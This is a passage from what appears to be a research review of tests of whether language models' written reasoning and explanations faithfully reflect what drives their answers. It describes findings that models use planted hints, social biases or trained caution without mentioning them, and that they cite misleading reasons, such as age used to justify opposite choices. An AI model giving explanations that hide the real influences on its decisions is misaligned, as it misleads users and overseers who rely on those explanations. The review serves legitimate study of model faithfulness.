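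*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces all the reasoning with a single set of three dots, citing an earlier finding that filler text gives more reliable measurements when it doesn't repeat. It counts the reasoning as faithful if the prediction then changes. Applied to a concept list, this test would show whether having the list matters at all, but not which concept matters or whether the label moves in the direction the concept implies.

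Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, work step by step. They make one step false, delete all the steps after it, and measure how much confidence the model loses in the right answer. Confidence here is the margin between the raw score of the right answer and that of the best wrong one, divided by the typical spread of that model's scores so that different models are comparable. Writing $M$ for the margin, the loss is

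$$\frac{M_{\text{clean}}-M_{\text{corrupt}}}{|M_{\text{clean}}|}\times 100.$$

A value of 50 means half the margin is lost, and a negative value means the corrupted text made the model more confident. The experiment covered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with 100 cases per task. On grade-school maths, the loss was 96.7 for Llama-3.1, 96.1 for DeepSeek-Coder and 61.5 for Gemma-2. On logic puzzles with invented words ("every wumpus is a zumpus"), it was 84.3 for DeepSeek-Coder, 20.6 for Llama-3.1 and −52.5 for Gemma-2, even though all three models got at least 99% of the puzzles right.

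Gemma's negative figure shows that corrupting the written reasoning did not undermine the answer, so the steps weren't supporting it in the way a reader would suppose. Ye and colleagues read the figure as "complete causal disconnection" from its reasoning, but that can't be right, because disconnected answers would score about zero and Gemma's confidence changed a good deal when the text changed. The gain in confidence may even come from the shorter text, since each corruption also removes the later steps.

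The effect was also usually strongest when the corrupted step came 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning, and it faded after that. A concept's place in a list might also matter, so an experimenter should vary the order of the concepts before ranking them by influence.

### Editing the items of a checklist

These experiments edit general reasoning, so they apply to concept lists only by analogy. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) edits something much closer to named concepts. In two of its four tasks, the model fills in a checklist of true-or-false items about a text, then gives a verdict.

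In one task, the model marks a student's chemistry answer by filling in six to eight rubric items, such as whether the student "correctly cites decreased electron electron repulsion". The grade is the number of items marked true. In one case Qwen-3 8B marked seven items true and gave 7. The researchers changed one item to false, leaving the student's answer and the other items unchanged. They put the edited checklist at the start of the model's reply and ended the text at "Final grade". The model then wrote 6, as the edited list required.

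The other checklist task is fact-checking. The model uses the supplied evidence to answer up to seven yes-or-no questions about a claim, then labels the claim supported or refuted.

Somov and colleagues chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns the checklist into the right verdict, so each edited checklist has exactly one correct verdict. This test is stricter than counting changed labels, since a grade that moves from 7 to 3 after one edit counts as a failure. They report how often the verdict matched the model's own checklist, how often it matched the edited one, and how often it matched both times. The table gives these percentages for four of the twelve models and the average over all twelve.

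| Model | Chemistry: own list | Chemistry: edited list | Chemistry: both | Fact-checking: own list | Fact-checking: edited list | Fact-checking: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | 63 | 71 | 52 | 72 | 41 | 31 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 85 | 86 | 75 | 85 | 60 | 50 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 70 | 77 | 64 | 81 | 74 | 59 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 83 | 83 | 70 | 45 | 12 | 10 |
| Average of twelve | 63 | 58 | 46 | 70 | 55 | 46 |

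The largest model followed 83% of the edited chemistry checklists but only 12% of the edited fact-checking ones. The most likely reason is that models could check the claims without a checklist, which is also the explanation Lanham and colleagues gave for their science questions. On average, models reached the right verdict on 82% of the claims with no checklist. They got only 27% of the chemistry grades right without one, because grading requires counting the rubric items in the checklist. Drug reviews are more like the claims, since most models can tell whether a review is favourable without listing anything first. This suggests that the label will often depend little on the concepts they list.

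The fact-checking figures may overstate how much models neglect the checklist. The instruction says to base the verdict on the checklist but, unlike the chemistry instruction, gives the rule for combining the answers only through worked examples. A model that used a different rule would fail the test even if it relied only on the checklist. Something like this probably happened, because the largest model's verdict matched its own unedited checklist only 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing between two verdicts.

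The newest models in these experiments are from the Qwen-3 family, released in 2025, and Somov and colleagues switched off its reasoning mode. Current systems are far more capable and often reason at length before they answer. They may depend less on a written list of concepts if greater ability makes the list less necessary, but these results can't establish that. Somov and colleagues point out that experimenters can't control the responses of most closed models in the way such edits require.

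### When the model overrules the edit

An altered concept often contradicts the input, and a capable model may then treat the concept as a mistake and give the label the input supports. Paul and colleagues found that GPT-4 treated altered maths steps as incorrect and went on to write correct ones, which they give as the reason for its low indirect effect.

When a model uses the review to overrule an edited concept list, its label depends on the review rather than the list. This behaviour is what matters to a doctor who wants to override a finding. The model might still be behaving sensibly, relying on its own concepts whenever they are right and departing from them only when somebody has falsified them. That possibility is a fair objection to calling GPT-4's reasoning decorative.

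Ending the text just before the label, as Somov and colleagues do, reduces the problem by leaving the model no room to write a correction, though it can still silently ignore the edit. Choosing ambiguous inputs helps more. If a patient writes that the drug "did something, I suppose", both values of "effective" are defensible, so there is no error to correct.

The prompt can also say that somebody may have altered the checklist and that the checklist takes priority. Somov and colleagues tried this on two models. The most forceful version told them to treat the list as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". For Qwen-3 8B, the share of cases that passed both before and after editing rose from 52% to 63% in chemistry but fell from 31% to 21% in fact-checking. For Llama-3.1 8B, it fell from 27% to 17% in chemistry but rose from 26% to 35% in fact-checking. A lack of clear instructions therefore doesn't seem to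 be the main reason models ignore edits. Even a large improvement would only show how a model behaves with the added instruction, not how it behaves in normal use.

Somov and colleagues tested more directly whether models resist edits because the edits contradict the input. When a model had filled in a checklist incorrectly, they replaced it with the correct one. If contradiction explained the resistance, models should follow corrected lists more often than falsified ones. Mostly they did the opposite, and the two rates were closest in fact-checking.

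So staying true to the input cannot explain all the failures. The comparison is imperfect because corrections occur only in cases the model got wrong, which are probably harder, and because a correction may change several items at once. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who plans to improve a model's labels by correcting its concepts.

### When several concepts each suffice

Suppose the list reads "effective: yes; symptoms improved: yes; would take again: yes", and the model answers "positive" if at least one answer is yes. Changing any one answer to "no" leaves the label the same. An experimenter who tests the concepts one at a time will conclude that none of them matters, although together they determine the label.

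Ye and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their design. If the model loses only a little confidence after they corrupt a step, it may hardly use that step, or the earlier steps may already have determined the answer.

Changing several concepts together can show whether the label depends on them when redundancy hides the effect of changing just one. Three yes-or-no concepts have eight combinations. If the model writes "positive" for every combination except three "no" values, then a single "yes" is enough for a positive label. Eight concepts have 256 combinations, which is still feasible to test for a short label, but the number doubles with each added concept. Changing all the values at once requires fewer runs. If the label still stays the same, redundancy among the concepts is not the explanation.

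One can also remove lines from the end of the list. *LIFT* (2025) uses a measure of this kind for reasoning steps $r_1,\ldots,r_n$, a question $q$ and an answer $a$:

$$s_i=\log p(a\mid q,r_1,\ldots,r_n)-\log p(a\mid q,r_1,\ldots,r_{i-1}).$$

The score $s_i$ is the support that the answer loses when step $i$ and everything after it are removed. If any one of three concepts is enough to support the answer, removing the last one or two barely reduces that support, and the loss appears only when all three are gone. Whichever concept comes first will therefore seem to determine the label, so the concepts should also be tested in other orders.

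Somov and colleagues' chemistry task doesn't have this problem, because each true item adds one to the grade, so editing any single item should change it. A label with only two values hides much more of the concepts' influence. Asking the model for a rating from 0 to 10 instead of "positive" or "negative", or recording the label's probability, would reveal more of that influence.

### When the edited text is unlike the model's own

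Language models can behave oddly on text of a kind they rarely encounter, so if a label changes after a clumsy edit, the clumsiness may be the cause. *LIFT* warns that an unnatural or inconsistent step can disturb later steps and the answer, and gives this as a reason to remove steps rather than falsify them. But removing steps can also produce unfamiliar text. Lanham and colleagues suggest that their strings of dots slightly lowered accuracy on some tasks because the model had seen little text like that in training.

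Paul and colleagues' results show that the indirect effect can depend heavily on the source of the reasoning. When ChatGPT used reasoning it had generated itself, the effect was 15.3 on the yes-or-no questions and 21.1 on the causal-understanding task. With GPT-4's reasoning, it fell to 2.6 and 4.6. On maths problems the source made little difference, with an effect of 56.3 for ChatGPT's own reasoning and 57.8 for GPT-4's. A low figure measured with text from another source may therefore understate how much a model relies on its own.

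Ye and colleagues reject a corrupted step if its length differs from the original's by more than two tokens. They also reject it if its perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text, is more than 1.5 times the original's for maths or 3.5 times for the other tasks.

Concept lists have an advantage here because "effective: no" is one of the two values the prompt allows, and the model often writes it about other reviews. Only its combination with this review is unusual. This limits the use of a perplexity filter. A filter that takes the review into account will discard the edits that most clearly contradict their reviews and keep those on ambiguous reviews, so the result will apply only to ambiguous reviews.

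Another reply is to have the model write the concepts many times and use whatever variation appears, which avoids inventing text. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a method of this type, Thought Branches, in its comparison of faithfulness tests. Thought Branches draws each reasoning step repeatedly, so the computation it needs grows with the number of steps multiplied by the number of draws. For concepts, the method works only where the model sometimes writes each value, so it could reveal nothing about a review for which the model always writes "effective: yes".

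### What hiding the input can show

If the model still says "positive" when the review is removed and only the concepts remain, the concepts were enough to produce the label in that run. This doesn't show whether the model uses the concepts or the review when it has both. The reverse experiment, which removes the concepts and keeps the review, has the same limit. Lanham and colleagues' model did as well on easy science questions without its reasoning as with it, which shows that the question was enough, not that the model ignored the reasoning when it had both.

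Running all four cases distinguishes information that is enough to produce the label from information the model actually uses. These probabilities of "positive" are invented to illustrate a model that follows the concepts only when it has no other information.

| | After "effective: yes" | After "effective: no" |
|---|---|---|
| Review shown | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Review hidden | 0.91 | 0.12 |

The label depends heavily on the concepts in a two-call system that withholds the review, but not when a user asks the same model for the concepts and the label in a single prompt. An experimenter who tested only the bottom row would find only the heavy dependence.

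The same distinction matters for another experiment by Somov and colleagues, in which models passed the checklist to a small program that worked out the verdict. In most cases, this removed almost all the failures to follow edits. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from difficulty in working out the verdict from the checklist. For a fourth task, in which models trace the execution of a short piece of code, they conclude instead that capable models had been bypassing the trace and computing the answer from the code. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the program removes both the difficult step and the model's chance to take the verdict straight from the input. To tell them apart, one could hide the input and have the model work out the verdict from the checklist without the program. If it succeeds, it can apply the rule, so its failures when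 it can see the input come from bypassing the checklist.

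## Experiments that change the concepts in the input

Changing a concept in the input and running the model again shows whether that concept influenced the label. Doing this for every concept in the drowsiness review, including those the model didn't mention, shows whether its explanation omitted a concept that influenced the label or cited one that made no difference.

This design doesn't test whether the label depends on the written concepts. The model writes its whole response again for the changed input, so a new label may follow from a new concept line or come straight from the new review.

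### Planted cues and swapped candidates

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues reported one of the first experiments of this kind. They added irrelevant cues to prompts, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert or a pattern in the positions of the example answers. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), the cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned the cues.

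Turpin and colleagues also adapted BBQ, a benchmark of ambiguous questions about two people. They added weak evidence, such as what each person was doing, to give a model that chose by stereotype something else to cite. Some explanations cited this evidence and hid the social bias. But the tests covered only that pattern, so they could not reveal influences nobody had suspected.

*Walk the Talk?* opens with a similar example. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, now a very old model, which of two applicants was more qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man, highly intelligent and compassionate. Candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. The model chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. The researchers then swapped the genders and changed nothing else. The model again chose the woman, now candidate A, in 70 of 100 trials.

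Candidate B's share fell from about 74% to 30% when the gender swap made B a man, so gender did make a difference. The explanations cited traits and skills in 85% of the original trials and age in 62%, but they never cited gender, before or after the swap.

The model gave age as a reason for opposite choices. When it chose the 26-year-old woman, its explanation was partly that youth might give her more energy and stamina. After the swap, it chose the 54-year-old woman and explained that her age suggested experience. Each argument sounds reasonable by itself, and only comparing them shows that something else influenced the choice.

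### How to compare effects with explanations

*Walk the Talk?* turns the comparison into a score. Take a question $x$ and one of its concepts, $C_m$. Suppose the concept could have $n$ other values, and let $x_v$ be the question after the concept changes to the value $v$. The causal concept effect is an average over these values:

$$CE(x,C_m)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{v}D_{KL}\big(P(Y\mid x_v)\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\big).$$

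$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$, which measures how far one distribution of answers is from another. It is zero when the two are the same and has no upper limit. For the nursing swap, the answers moved from 26% A and 74% B to 70% A and 30% B, which gives

$$0.70\ln\frac{0.70}{0.26}+0.30\ln\frac{0.30}{0.74}\approx 0.42.$$

The divergence shows that the answers changed, but readers need the percentages to see whom the change favoured.

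The explanation-implied effect, $EE(x,C_m)$, is the probability that an explanation presents the concept as having affected the answer. For gender in the nursing example, it is 0. The formal definition also averages over explanations of the changed questions, but the experiments used only explanations of the original questions, partly because an explanation should not be expected to mention a concept that the experimenter has removed.

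Faithfulness is then the Pearson correlation between the two sets of numbers, taken across all the concepts in a question:

$$\mathcal{F}(x)=PCC\big(CE(x,C),\,EE(x,C)\big).$$

It approaches 1 when the explanations cite the more influential concepts more often, and it is negative when they mostly cite the less influential ones.

The faithfulness score can be misleading because it is a correlation, which ignores the absolute size of the effects. In one question, a wheelchair user types on a laptop and a jogger writes in a notebook, and the model has to say who is productive. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the effect was 0.03 for the two people's activities, 0.02 for their shared location and 0.02 for their physical abilities. Its explanations always cited the activities and never the other two concepts. The faithfulness score was 0.82, although none of the three concepts made a noticeable difference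 to the answer. This is a reason to check the effect sizes before trusting a high score.

### From edited questions to estimates

To apply the definitions, the researchers had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question, with their current values and plausible alternatives. GPT-4o then rewrote the question, either removing a concept or replacing its value. In the questions about two people, a replacement swapped the information between them. Each model under study answered every version 50 times, writing its explanation before its answer. The 30 BBQ questions had 298 versions, which produced 14,900 responses per model.

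Fifty answers give only a rough estimate of a distribution, so the researchers pooled information across questions with a Bayesian hierarchical model. For each change, the model compares the probability of an answer $y$ with that of a baseline answer $y_b$:

$$\ln\frac{P(y)}{P(y_b)}=\alpha_y+\beta_y I,\qquad \beta_y\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_K).$$

$I$ is 1 for the changed question and 0 for the original, so $\beta_y$ is the shift that the change produces. All concepts in the same category $K$ share $\sigma_K$, the typical size of such shifts. If identity concepts often change answers elsewhere in the dataset, $\sigma_K$ is large and the estimated shift here can be large too. If they rarely do, the estimate is pulled more strongly towards zero, because an apparent shift is more likely to be noise. The mean is zero because gender might favour candidate A in one question and candidate B in another.

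Pooling works less well when a category contains dissimilar concepts. GPT-4o proposed 40 categories for BBQ, too many to share much information, so the researchers merged them into identity, behaviour and context. Race, wealth and disability then shared one $\sigma_K$. If a model responds strongly to race and hardly at all to wealth, pooling will pull its estimated effects for the two towards each other.

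The correlation is also hard to estimate, because a question usually has fewer than ten concepts and sometimes only three. The researchers rescaled both sets of numbers within each question so that the slope of a regression line equals the correlation, and assumed that the slopes for different questions lie around a common average. This helps estimate the average for a dataset, but the uncertainty for single questions remains large. On one question with three concepts, GPT-4o scored −0.34, with a 90% credible interval from −0.92 to 0.28, so even the sign is uncertain.

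### Hidden caution and misreported symptoms

The table gives the average scores, with 90% credible intervals, for 30 BBQ questions and 30 questions about patients from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions.

| Model | Social bias (BBQ) | Medicine (MedQA) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

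The oldest model has the highest score on both tasks, but the intervals overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain. Even a certain ranking would be a poor guide to choosing a model, because the models left out different things.

One BBQ question describes a man talking softly and a woman walking around a room after a party, and asks who was acting calmly and reasonably. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly answered that there was not enough information, and chose the man in only 26% of responses. When the researchers removed the genders, it chose the person talking softly in 84%. When it declined to choose, it explained only that the question was ambiguous, but the question was just as ambiguous without the genders. The most likely cause is safety training that discourages models from judging people whose social identity is given. This caution may be desirable, but the model's explanations did not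 mention it.

GPT-4o left out a similar influence more often than GPT-3.5 did, while GPT-3.5 more often left out plain social bias. The researchers suggest GPT-3.5's omissions may be more harmful, despite its higher score.

An explanation can also seem to cite something irrelevant. Another question describes a Black man fidgeting with his pockets and a White woman asking about prices, and asks who was trying to buy drugs. Claude often declined to answer, saying it did not want to reinforce racial stereotypes. But it declined just as often when the question did not mention race or gender, so the measured effect of identity was small. The explanation could still be true. The lack of information was enough reason to decline, but race may have been another, and removing one concept at a time can't detect that.

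In the medical questions, the researchers only removed concepts, because they could not easily judge what a changed test result would imply. One question asked for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, refused fluids and meals, and insisted that she was fat. Her mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers (0.32), but the model's explanations never cited it. They always cited her vital signs (effect 0.07) and nearly always cited her refusal of treatment (effect 0.10).

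A doctor who read those explanations would check the wrong evidence. But the question mentions the patient's mental status and her anorexia in the same sentence. If the edit also removed or weakened the mention of anorexia, part of the measured effect comes from that diagnosis rather than her mental status.

Explanations did much better on the five of the 30 BBQ questions where the text settled the answer. In one, somebody "stayed in the driver's seat" and the question was who had stayed in the car. All three models scored 0.95 on these five, and in the two published examples their explanations cited the decisive behaviour every time. Explanations may therefore be least reliable in the ambiguous cases where people most want them.

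### Searching for concepts nobody suspected

*Walk the Talk?* lists the concepts already in each question. *Biases in the Blind Spot* looks for influences across a whole task and can add concepts that an input didn't contain. A language model is given 30 inputs, but none of the tested model's responses, and proposes concepts that might matter. It then produces two versions of each input, one that promotes a proposed concept and one that diminishes it.

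The test uses pairs of inputs that receive different decisions. Let $D^+$ be the pairs in which only the version promoting the concept succeeds, and $D^-$ the pairs in which only the other version does. If the concept has no influence, the two groups should differ in size only by chance. The researchers tested the difference with McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, and set a stricter threshold for significance the more concepts they tested. They called a significant concept an unverbalized bias if the model cited it in at most 30% of the pairs with different decisions. "Bias" here means any systematic influence, fair or unfair.

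In one loan application, the researchers changed a single sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version, citing the applicant's debt relative to income. It approved the other, with the explanation that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. Across 2,500 applications, it approved those from members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 90 loans. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

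The experiment covered seven models and three tasks: hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured names associated with Black applicants, mostly by 3 to 5 percentage points. The models' output usually didn't mention this. The experiment also found influences that earlier studies had not looked for. QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points for a software job that didn't ask for Spanish, and two Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone.

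To test the method, the researchers instructed a model to follow particular biases and either hide or state them. The method found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly flagged none of the 40 stated ones. It can still miss a bias that the model mentions misleadingly, because it counts any reference to a concept as part of the justification as citing it, even a statement that the concept is "not a factor". In loan decisions, Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes mentioned an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. If the background did change the decision, this explanation is worse than not mentioning the background at all, yet the method would not report the bias.

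### Hints that models use but do not mention

A planted hint is easier to control than a concept such as age, because an experimenter can add it without rewriting the rest of the question. Chen and colleagues (2025) added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) gives rates of 1–20% for the same work. Both models' averages are higher than that, so the lower rates must describe particular hints or settings.

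Chen and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning that rewards correct outcomes would help, but the gains were modest and soon levelled off. Models that learned during training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 models with public weights, including several from late 2025 and early 2026, such as Qwen3.5-27B and MiniMax-M2.5. The experiment used 498 questions, and a hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint in these cases ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. So the low rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 do not hold for reasoning models in general, though even the best of the 12 failed to acknowledge about one in ten of the hints that changed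 its answer.

How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged consistency hints least, at 35.5%, followed by sycophancy hints, which appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user, at 53.9%. Young had expected the lowest rates for hints in metadata and hints that exploited the grading system. A model's rate for planted hints is therefore weak evidence about whether it would mention a candidate's age.

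A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only about 28.6% of their answer texts. This is the most worrying result for people who read only the final response, because most of them would not learn about the hint. The evidence doesn't establish Young's suggestion that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. Thinking is usually much longer than the answer, so it has more chances to contain a keyword, and a model can mention a hint without recognising that the hint changed its answer.

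These rates also depend on how acknowledgements are classified. Young reports that three automated methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For sycophancy hints, agreement between two of the methods was as low as $\kappa=0.06$, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Other experiments that use a language model as the judge have the same weakness, but its size varies. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, two people labelled 100 samples and agreed with each other at $\kappa=0.74$, while the judge model agreed with their consensus at $\kappa=0.67$. Most of the model's mistakes were finding a mention where the people did not, which would make the method miss some biases rather than invent them. For the nursing example, *Walk the Talk?* checked 20 explanations by hand and found no errors in the judge's decisions.

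### When the edit changes more than one concept

An edit meant to change one concept often changes others. In the question about buying drugs, GPT-4o was supposed to change only the people's races but also changed their genders. The researchers noticed this and relabelled the concept "social identities", so the measured effect is that of race and gender combined. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, an automated check for unwanted changes removed 42% of the proposed concepts. Some odd inputs still passed the check, including the loan applicant above, a Hindu named Miguel Garcia.

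Correlated concepts raise a harder problem, because even a perfect edit may not show what people want to know. Suppose an experimenter changes a nurse's age from 50 to 25 but leaves her 20 years of experience. The edit isolates age, but it describes an impossible nurse, so the model's response may reveal little about how it uses age in realistic cases. If the experimenter also shortens her experience, the nurse is believable, but the edit no longer shows whether age or experience affected the response.

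Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, take the second course. They write down a set of equations that determine how the concepts affect one another, and then have GPT-4o turn the resulting values into text. In one dataset, a nurse's age group $A$ and her years in the job $T$, both coded from 0 to 2, have the relation

$$T=\min\big(2,\max(0,\mathrm{round}(0.8A+\varepsilon_T))\big),$$

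where $\varepsilon_T$ is random noise. If the noise is 0, a nurse in the oldest group ($A=2$) has 20 to 25 years in the job ($T=2$). Changing her to the youngest group ($A=0$) also moves her to 4 to 9 years ($T=0$). To make the counterfactual input, Toker and colleagues keep all the noise from the original, change one concept, recalculate those it affects, and have GPT-4o write the new text from the same template and personal details. They call the result a structural counterfactual.

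In *LIBERTy*, changing a nurse's age also changes the nurse's experience, so the prediction will change even if the model uses only experience. An explanation that cites experience and not age would then be correct about the model but would seem to omit an influential concept. *Walk the Talk?* avoids this problem by defining a concept's effect with all other concepts held fixed, although its edits don't always keep them fixed.

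*LIBERTy* contains three datasets: interviews with nurses about workplace violence, forum posts describing symptoms, and personal statements from job applicants. Toker and colleagues used them to compare methods that estimate a concept's effect from outside the model. They did not test explanations that models write about themselves, but their results are relevant to tests of such explanations because one of the methods has a language model edit the input, much as *Walk the Talk?* does.

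Their main measure, order-faithfulness, checks whether a method ranks effects correctly. For two concept changes $\vec c_1$ and $\vec c_2$, it is the share of possible labels for which

$$\mathrm{sign}\big(E(\vec c_1)-E(\vec c_2)\big)=\mathrm{sign}\big(M(\vec c_1)-M(\vec c_2)\big),$$

where $E$ is the effect found with the structural counterfactual and $M$ is the method's estimate. Guessing the signs would give about 0.5. The best method scored 0.74. It searches other texts that GPT-4o wrote for the same dataset and picks those most similar to the input that already have the new concept value, using a small model trained on the task to judge similarity. Matching texts by their predicted concepts scored 0.69, and matching them with general-purpose text representations scored 0.64 or 0.65. Edits by a language model scored 0.49, no better than guessing.

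This is a reason for caution about edited inputs, but it doesn't refute the studies that use them. GPT-4o produced the reference texts by rewriting the whole text, so they can differ from an edited text in ways unrelated to the concept. The published comparison of prompts doesn't support the idea that the edits failed because they kept related concepts fixed while the reference let them change. On the job applications, telling the editing model to keep every other concept fixed gave an order-faithfulness of 0.58. The prompt that allowed related concepts to change, which Toker and colleagues describe as the best, gave 0.54.

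They also measured how strongly the models' predictions responded to demographic changes, and compared this with the true effect in the equations.

| | Violence: race | Violence: gender | Violence: age | Hiring: race | Hiring: gender | Hiring: age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| True effect | 0.48 | 1.27 | 1.15 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.91 |

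Toker and colleagues conclude that proprietary models are much less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because of post-training. But GPT-4o is the only proprietary model they tested, and it responded to race in the violence task more strongly than the equations justify. Llama-3.1, whose weights are public, was less sensitive than GPT-4o in that task. Neither model had trained on these invented datasets, so neither could have learned how strongly race or age should matter in them. That could explain much of the gap without any special training against bias.

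### From separate effects to a causal graph

In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) investigate how the concepts a model perceives affect one another and the label it assigns. The model first labels a set of texts and proposes concepts that distinguish the labels. For each text, it then marks which labels each concept supports. A headache, for example, might support both migraine and sinusitis.

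Ordinary texts contain only some combinations of concepts, so the model also writes new texts. Starting from "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light", it might remove the sensitivity to light so that the text points less towards migraine. It keeps the new text only if the intended concept has changed and no more than one or two others have. If an edit fails this test, the model can try again up to five times. Repeating this process produces a chain of texts, each an edit of an earlier one. A causal discovery algorithm then draws a graph of the concepts and the label, inferring the arrows from patterns of statistical dependence.

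The acceptance rule is meant to exclude edits that change too much, but the same model writes each edit and judges whether it succeeded, so it may miss the same side effect both times.

Nobody knows the true graph, so Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tested whether the concepts with arrows into the label predict it well. For Gemini 2 Flash on disease diagnosis, those concepts predicted 67% of the model's labels, compared with an average of 61% for other sets of concepts and 33% for guessing. The advantage appeared for all three models and all three tasks. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the other sets include very small ones that could hardly predict well. It is also weaker because the concept values include which labels the model thinks each concept supports, which is already part of the answer.

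The method has a more serious limit as a test of whether a label depends on its stated concepts. It builds the graph on the assumption that the text affects the label only through the concepts, and doesn't test this. If a model took its diagnosis straight from the text, every path to the diagnosis in the graph would still pass through a concept.

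## Experiments that predict the model's labels from its explanation

If an explanation captures how a model decides, it should help an observer predict the model's labels on other inputs. Researchers can test this without editing the model's answer or accessing its internals.

Suppose the model labels the drowsiness review "positive" and explains that the medicine was effective. The observer then reads a review of a medicine that did nothing and had no side effects, and predicts its label twice, first without the explanation and then with it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the two predictions as

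$$\hat y'_1=P(x,y,x'),\qquad \hat y'_2=P(x,y,e,x'),$$

where $P$ is the observer, $x$ and $y$ are the original input and label, $e$ is the explanation and $x'$ is the new input. The model labels $x'$ in a separate run. If the second prediction is right more often over many such pairs, the explanation helps.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) called this property counterfactual simulatability and measured how accurately observers predicted the model's answers once they had its explanation. An explanation can fail this test even when the answer is true. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a model answers that dolphins swim because "all aquatic animals swim", then answers that starfish don't.

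### Predicting from a stated rule

The most literal observer applies the explanation and knows nothing else. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, tested explanations this way. They showed four models 100 or 200 examples of items, each with the label HELP or HURT according to a hidden rule. In one prompt, the model labelled new items directly. In another it stated the rule, and the researchers scored the labels that this rule gives to the same items. (They call the whole rule a concept. In the vocabulary used here, each condition in the rule is closer to a concept.)

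Each item has seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high. To build a rule, the researchers picked three or four attributes and gave each a level constraint, such as "low or medium". The other four never affect the label. Depending on the form of the rule, an item gets the label HELP if it meets all the constraints, at least one of them, or a threshold number (two out of three or three out of four).

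For example, a rule may constrain $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_4$ each to be low or medium. An item with $x_1$ low, $x_2$ medium and $x_4$ high is labeled HURT if it must meet all three constraints, but HELP if meeting one or two is enough. The prompt gave the form of the rule, so the model had to find only the attributes, the levels and any threshold.

If the examples fitted several rules, a model's stating the wrong one would prove little. Liu and colleagues checked every rule of the permitted kind and confirmed that exactly one always fitted all 200 examples. With 100 examples, this was true for 47 of the 48 rules.

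The table gives the range across the four models. Guessing would get half the labels right.

| Constraints an item must meet | Direct labels correct | Labels from the stated rule correct | Stated rule equivalent to the hidden one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72–83% | 52–63% | 0–6% |
| At least one | 69–80% | 50–51% | 0% |
| A threshold number | 67–73% | 51–53% | 0% |

The models labelled items far better than their own rules did. The most consistent mistake in the rules was listing too many attributes. They listed between 6.6 and 7.5 on average, which is nearly all of them, and never exactly the right set. When meeting one constraint is enough for an item to be labelled HELP, a rule that lists seven attributes and allows only one level of each labels almost everything HELP, because a random item fails all seven constraints with probability $(2/3)^7\approx0.06$. That is probably why the middle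 row of the table is at chance.

The models often got the levels wrong too. For the attributes a model correctly listed, it gave exactly the right levels 38–71% of the time when all constraints had to hold, but only 5–24% of the time when one was enough. When it was wrong, it usually allowed an extra level, such as "low or medium" for an attribute that had to be low. It found the right threshold at most 3% of the time, and three of the four models always erred by setting it too high.

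Difficulty in applying a rule explains little of this gap. When the researchers supplied the correct rule in plain language, the models labelled 76–100% of items correctly. The gap also appeared on a real mushroom dataset, where Qwen2.5-72B got 96% of labels right when labelling directly and 67% when working from its stated rule.

The models' direct labels were often wrong, so a wrong rule could still explain a model well if it reproduced that model's errors. With two labels, the rule and the direct label disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong, so the published counts show how often they disagreed. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B gave about 255 correct direct labels. Its rule reversed 84 of them, and was right in 18 further cases where the direct label was wrong. The other models' rules reversed 32–39% of their correct direct labels. The stated rules were therefore poor descriptions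 of both the models' behaviour and the hidden rule.

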